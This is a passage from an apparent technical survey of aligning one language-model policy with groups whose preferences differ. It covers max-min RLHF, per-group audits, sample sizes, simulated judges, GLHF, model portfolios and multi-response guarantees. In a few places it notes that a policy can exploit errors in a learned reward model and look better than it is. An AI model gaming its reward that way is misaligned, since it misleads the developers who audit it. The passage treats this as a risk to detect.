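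The average can also fall simply because max-min does what it promises. In the 80/20 population, moving from A to the max-min mixture lowers the head-count average from 8 to 6.36. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too cautious, and offer a trade-off parameter that combines the worst group's result with the average. A similar compromise for returns would maximise

(1 − χ) × average return + χ × lowest return

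In the running example, this selects A if χ is below about 0.17, B if χ is between 0.17 and 0.55, and the max-min mixture if χ is higher. How to tune χ for a particular application remains an open question.

### When the smallest group has the least data

Max-min can put most of the weight on a group whose reward the developer knows least about. If only a few people supplied that group's comparisons, the policy can score higher by exploiting errors in the learned reward without serving the group better. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studied how MaxMin-RLHF performs as the minority's share of the data shrinks.

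Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy resembles Zhong and colleagues' low-rank model. Everyone's comparisons help to identify a few shared traits, such as conciseness, and each group has its own weights on them. The method also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the learned rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. This can't hold in general, because a group with no comparisons provides no evidence about its weights. Zhong and colleagues' bound does depend on each group's own data.

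The researchers tested the idea with programmed preferences. In one task, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that cared mostly that they were positive. When the minority supplied 1% of the comparisons, its average score was 0.59 with separate rewards and 0.69 with shared traits. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81.

In the other task, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved school mathematics problems. The majority wanted brief solutions, the minority wanted detailed explanations structured around questions, and both groups cared somewhat about correctness. The table shows how often the minority preferred each policy's answers to those of a policy trained on the true rewards.

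| Minority's share of the data | Separate rewards | Shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Separate rewards did much worse at 5% than at 1%, even though they had more data. A slightly more detailed but still inaccurate reward may have given the policy more to exploit, but the experiment didn't test this. At 15% and above, separate rewards did better than shared traits, perhaps because the benefit of sharing no longer outweighed what the traits left out of the minority's preferences. A developer can choose between the two by checking how well each reward predicts held-out comparisons from the smaller group. If that group is very small, collecting enough comparisons may be the hardest part.

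## Measuring what each group gives up and deciding whether one policy is enough

After training a shared policy, the developer has to audit each group separately to find out what it got from the policy. An overall average can't show this. In the 80/20 population, for example, A has the highest average but gives the second group nothing. The audit also shows how much each group would gain from a policy of its own, which helps the developer decide whether one policy is enough.

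### Levels, gaps and the cost of sharing

The developer first sets aside some people from each group and keeps their judgements out of training. Each group's score comes only from its own members. The developer reports each group's score and the gap between groups, then compares each score with what the group would get from the best policy trained for it alone. The table gives these results for four policies in the running example.

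| Policy | Returns | Gap | Share of own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 and 0 | 10 | 100% and 0% |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 and 5 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| Always B | 7 and 6 | 1 | 70% and 60% |
| Max-min mixture of B and C | 6.36 each | 0 | 64% each |

Ranking by the gap alone would put the coin toss above B, as the Gini index did. The last column shows what the users lose by sharing a policy. B gives them 70% and 60% of their best, so they give up 3 and 4 units.

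These percentages depend on where each user's reward scale puts zero, so it helps to report gains over the reference policy too. If the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often, B gives the first user 31% of the largest possible gain and the second user 14%. Win rates need neither a zero point nor a unit, but they measure how often a user prefers a response rather than how much reward it gives. The first user prefers A to B 95% of the time, so B would win only 5% of comparisons with that user's own policy, although it gives that user 7 of the 10 units of reward.

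Comparing the shared policy with each group's own policy is fair only if both start from the same model and use the same KL penalty. A small group may also have too few preference comparisons to train a good policy of its own. It can then seem to lose nothing by sharing, because its own policy is a poor benchmark.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a small gap going with worse service. The researchers had nine older open models answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey while playing members of 2,420 subpopulations in 59 countries. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities and people's actual answers, so a perfect match scores 1. They measured inequality as the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean.

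ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal model, with an inequality of 0.029, but its reported scores imply an average accuracy of about 0.68. GLM-4-9B had the highest average, 0.74, with an inequality of 0.049. A country two standard deviations below the average would score about 0.67 with GLM-4-9B and 0.64 with ChatGLM3-6B, so the more equal model is probably worse even for badly served countries. Jian and colleagues warn that a uniformly poor model can look equal, and they report accuracy alongside equality. But their combined score, a geometric mean of the inequality and the average divergence, still ranks ChatGLM3-6B first, so the two separate numbers are more informative.

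### How many judgements an audit needs

If a policy's true win rate is p, the standard error of a win rate measured on n independent judgements is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate near 50%, the standard error with 50 prompts is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points either way. The tests of MaxMin-RLHF described earlier used 50 prompts to detect differences of 2 to 8 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 judgements. A developer needs about 768 judgements from each group to measure the difference between two groups that precisely.

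Errors also make a policy look less fair than it is. Suppose eight groups all have a true win rate of 50%. With 50 judgements from each, the best and worst groups will differ by about 20 points on average by chance. Even with 384 judgements each, the expected gap is about 7 points. A developer can estimate this effect by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the gap. The real gap is evidence of unequal service only if it is clearly larger than the shuffled ones.

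Many judgements from a few people give less information than the same number from many people. If each person gives m judgements with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, with a correlation of 0.2, 400 judgements from 40 people are equivalent to about 143 independent ones. Repeated tests on the same data raise a similar problem. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* reports averages over 100 overlapping splits of its data into training and test sets. Treating those splits as independent would have made the standard errors about 3.5 times too small, so the paper corrects for the overlap.

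### Groups that overlap

Most people belong to several groups at once, so group averages can be higher than the average for everyone. An example adapted from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* has equal numbers of urban retirees, rural retirees and rural workers. Everyone values one response at 1 and another at 0, but the policy gives the good response only to rural retirees. The average is ½ for retired people and ½ for rural people, but only ⅓ for the whole population, because rural retirees count towards both groups' averages. The simplest safeguard is to include the whole population as one of the groups.

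Averages for broad groups can also hide a badly served combination. If the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, and a policy serves only younger women and older men well, then men, women, younger people and older people all have the same average. Checking every combination becomes impractical with many characteristics, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations. A developer can check the combinations with enough people to measure and list the others as unmeasured.

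Jian and colleagues found such a hidden loss when they tested a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Arabic text. Accuracy rose by about 1.6% on average for Arabic-speaking countries. It rose by 3.4% in Morocco but fell by 1.2% in Jordan. An audit that treated Arabic speakers as a single group would have missed the loss in Jordan.

### Simulated users and reward models as judges

Developers often use language models to play the users because human judgements are expensive, but this can hide the conflict that an audit should measure. When Jian and colleagues asked how much people trust their families, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans answered "trust completely". GLM-4-9B gave that answer a probability of around 40% for both countries. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis were closer to real Americans than to real Iraqis.

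In the running example, suppose a simulated second user's rewards drift halfway towards the first user's. The rewards for A, B and C are then 5, 6.5 and 5 instead of 0, 6 and 10. B becomes the simulated user's favourite, so the second user seems to give up nothing when the shared policy chooses B, but the real user gives up 4 units.

The language of the prompt can matter too. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B, answering as Jordanians, put all its probability on freedom when prompted in English and 79% on security when prompted in Arabic. Telling a model how the same subpopulation had answered three related questions was a more dependable remedy. It reduced inequality across countries in nearly all the models, and in GLM-4-9B the inequality fell from 0.049 to as little as 0.026. However, this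 requires real answers from the group. Newer models may also simulate people better, so a developer should first compare the simulated judgements with a sample of real ones from every group.

A reward model is even less reliable for evaluating a policy that was trained on it, because the policy may have learned to exploit its errors. Suppose the second user values a response D at 2, but the learned reward scores it at 11. Training leads the policy to D, and an audit with the same reward model then shows a return of 11, more than the user's true best of 10. A second reward model fitted to comparisons from different people would catch some of these errors but could share others, so the final check should include human judgements.

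### Ordinary alignment training across 59 countries

Jian and colleagues also tested whether common alignment methods improve accuracy and equality together. They trained five models with direct preference optimisation and group relative policy optimisation, using comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Humans labelled one version of the data, and a GPT model labelled the other.

Training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality. Most of the trained models were no more accurate than their starting models, and inequality grew or stayed about the same in most settings. Human labels preserved accuracy better than GPT labels but did not consistently reduce inequality.

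This is good evidence that a developer can't rely on general alignment data to serve every country well. It does not show that learning each group's reward fails, because the training included no separate reward for each country. The prompt also named the country whose survey answers the models had to predict, so they could give different answers for different countries.

### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

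If the audit shows that groups give up a lot by sharing one policy, the developer can give the policy information about the user as input. This is easy when the groups are separate, because the developer can train one policy for each. If groups overlap, a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three of them but can receive only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each.

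Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), the method that *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* introduced in October 2026, trains a single group-conditioned policy for this case. It keeps a set of response probabilities and a weight for each group. Each user gets a weighted average of the probabilities for their groups. During training, each user compares two responses, one drawn from the probabilities they would currently get and one drawn at random from the rest. The method then updates every group to which the user belongs:

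1. It shifts the group's probabilities towards the winning response and away from the losing one, within a KL limit.
2. It raises the group's weight if the group's own probabilities would have done better in this comparison than the average the user got, and lowers it if they would have done worse.

The final policy picks a training round at random and uses the probabilities from that round.

The guarantee covers all the groups at once. Define the margin of one policy over another as its chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. With high probability, no fixed set of response probabilities has an average margin over the GLHF policy, within any group, of more than

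8·√(R·H/nₖ) + 8·R·H/nₖ

Here nₖ is the expected number of people from group k in the training data, and R is one less than the number of possible responses. H depends on the KL limit, the required confidence and the logarithm of the number of groups. Adding groups therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, but the guarantee is weak for small groups. When there is plenty of data, the bound for a group with 1% of the users is about ten times the bound for the whole population.

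A group's distortion compares the policy with the best single set of probabilities for that group. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion approaches the limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population, about 2.5 at κ = 5. The distortion is much lower when a group's members agree, and it approaches 1 if they all share a favourite response that the KL limit allows. But if group membership is unrelated to what people want, no method can improve on the general limit.

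#### Coffee ratings

The main experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and used other people's ratings to measure the results. They studied six groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

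| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the 95% interval for GLHF's advantage over Nash learning is 0.15 to 0.25. But choosing a coffee at random also did much better than Nash learning for the worst-served group. Nash learning had moved towards the majority's favourites, which left several smaller groups worse off than random choice did. For the population as a whole, knowing the groups hardly mattered, with a distortion of 0.99 for GLHF and 1.01 for Nash learning. GLHF therefore mainly protected people with unusual tastes.

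The theory explains little of this result. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes the distortion bound infinite. When choices were noisier (κ = 4), the figures were similar, at 1.09 and 1.27. The bound on margins is also uninformative at this sample size. It is about 2.5 for the roughly 435 people aged 45 or over in each training set, but a margin can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 190,000 people from that group.

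The researchers also chose some groups because their tastes differed from the majority's, which favours a method that uses groups. They did not test other methods that use groups, so a separate policy for each combination of groups might have done as well.

### Small portfolios of models

Another option is to train a few models with different weights and send each user to the most suitable one. In the running example, if one model always answers A, another always answers B and a third always answers C, one of them is the best policy for any weighting. Keeping only the A and C models loses up to 23% of the best weighted sum, reached at equal weights. Keeping only the B model loses up to 40%, reached when all the weight is on the second user.

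*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, PALM, for finding such a portfolio without training a model for every weighting. PALM trains a new model only where the existing ones might fall too far short. It relies on the best weighted sum being a convex function of the weights, which means that the best score at a point between two weightings can't be above the straight line between their best scores.

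The earlier search for weights took five training runs to confirm every corner of the frontier in the running example. PALM could stop after three, at w = 1, 0 and 0.5, which find A, C and B. The straight lines between their scores show that, for every weighting, at least one of these models is within 15% of the best, which may be close enough for the developer. PALM then removes any model the others make unnecessary.

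Kim and colleagues prove that for d rewards, the portfolio needs at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d − 1)

models. The parameter μ limits the relative shortfall to 2μ, and α controls an additional absolute error. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 560 models for two rewards and 86 million for four, so it is far too loose to guide a budget. The experiments needed very few models. The table shows the largest shortfall at any of the weightings tested.

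| Rewards | Models kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and helpfulness in mathematics | 1 | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Brevity and helpfulness in mathematics | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1 | 44% | 61% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Four qualities, including coherence and safety | 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% |
| Four qualities, including coherence and safety | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

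One model was nearly enough for the mathematics task, but balancing helpfulness with harmlessness needed two. Results like these help in deciding whether to share a policy because they show how much each additional model would help. PALM's advantage partly reflects extra training, since it trained 11 or 12 models to find its final five, while the evenly spaced portfolio trained only five. For the four qualities, the researchers also scored the policies with the reward model used in training, so the results show how well the portfolio covers that reward model's trade-offs, but not how much people would like the answers.

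A portfolio also needs a way to match users to models. Kim and colleagues suggest offering the models as a menu of presets, so people can compare example answers instead of stating their weights.

### Several responses to choose from

A system that knows nothing about the user can also show several responses and let the user pick one. Suppose it draws two responses, each by a coin toss between A and C. Each user finds their favourite among them three quarters of the time, for an average reward of 7.5. That is better for both users than B, although the coin toss is worse than B when the system gives only one response. If the system always shows A and C together, each user gets 10.

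*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that k responses can win at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons against any policy that gives one response. Two responses can guarantee a 67% win rate, and four can guarantee 80%. The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit a response and the user picks the best. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, so by symmetry each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching to another policy, so when the system draws k responses from the equilibrium policy, a rival response wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

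No method can guarantee more in general. If the rival also draws ℓ responses from its own policy, the best possible guarantee falls to k/(k + ℓ), which is 50% when k = ℓ.

Drawing more responses from an ordinary policy may not help. If the first group makes up 60% of people in the running example, Nash learning without a KL limit produces a policy that always answers A, so ten draws give ten copies of A and the second group still gets nothing. A policy designed for several responses can also do badly when the system shows only one. If it is designed for four, showing one lowers the guaranteed win rate from 80% to 20%.

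The guarantee can also be weak for a minority. In the 80/20 population, suppose everyone always picks the response they like best. Four responses that never include C would satisfy the 80% guarantee, because the first group prefers everything else to C. With five responses, the guarantee rises to 83%, but the policy could meet it even if it shows C to the second group only one time in six. A developer should therefore measure how often each group finds a response it likes.

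These results are theoretical, and the paper includes no experiments with language models. It assumes that users pick well, but many people won't want to read five answers. An automatic selector could choose for them, although it would make mistakes and, like a group-conditioned policy, would need information about the user.

### What a shared policy protects

Serving users separately works only if the system identifies them correctly. Suppose it gives A to users it identifies as the first and C to those it identifies as the second, and a misidentified user gets nothing. The first user does better than with B only if the system is right more than 70% of the time, and the second only if it is right more than 60% of the time. These percentages match the audit because each is the share of the user's best reward that B already provides. A group that gets most of its best reward from a shared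 policy therefore has little to gain from uncertain guesses about its members.

A shared policy also treats everyone who asks the same question alike, which matters most for information that people need. In the earlier example about college applications, a policy that adapts to income could fail to mention the Pell Grant to students it misclassifies as well off. A developer can adapt tone to the user and still require the same facts for everyone.

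Privacy is another reason to use one policy for everyone. GLHF requires people's group membership both in training and in use, and the coffee study's groups included ones based on age, gender and having children. If the system gives answer A only to the first group, anyone who sees A on a person's screen also learns which group the system put them in. A menu of presets reduces this problem because users choose a style without stating their age or gender. Users could also decline to state a characteristic. In the coffee study, people who had not reported one stayed in the group for everyone but were left out of the groups defined by that characteristic.

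One policy is also easier to check than several. With five overlapping groups, users can have up to 32 combinations of memberships, and each combination may get different answers. Collecting 384 judgements for each would take about 12,000 judgements in total. Kim and colleagues keep portfolios small partly because human review and adversarial testing of each candidate model can be expensive.

For private answers, one policy is enough if the audit shows that no group would gain more than the margin of error from its own policy. If some groups would gain a lot and the difference is a matter of taste, the developer can offer a choice of responses or presets before trying to infer who the user is. Group-conditioned answers are easiest to justify when the gain is large, users have willingly stated their group, and the system rarely gets that group wrong.

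None of these alternatives removes the conflict when one decision applies to everyone, as with the shared thermostat or a public notice. A system could show a committee several drafts, but the members would still need a rule for choosing one. In these cases the developer must choose weights or a fairness criterion, and everyone affected can see from the audit what each group gives up under that choice.
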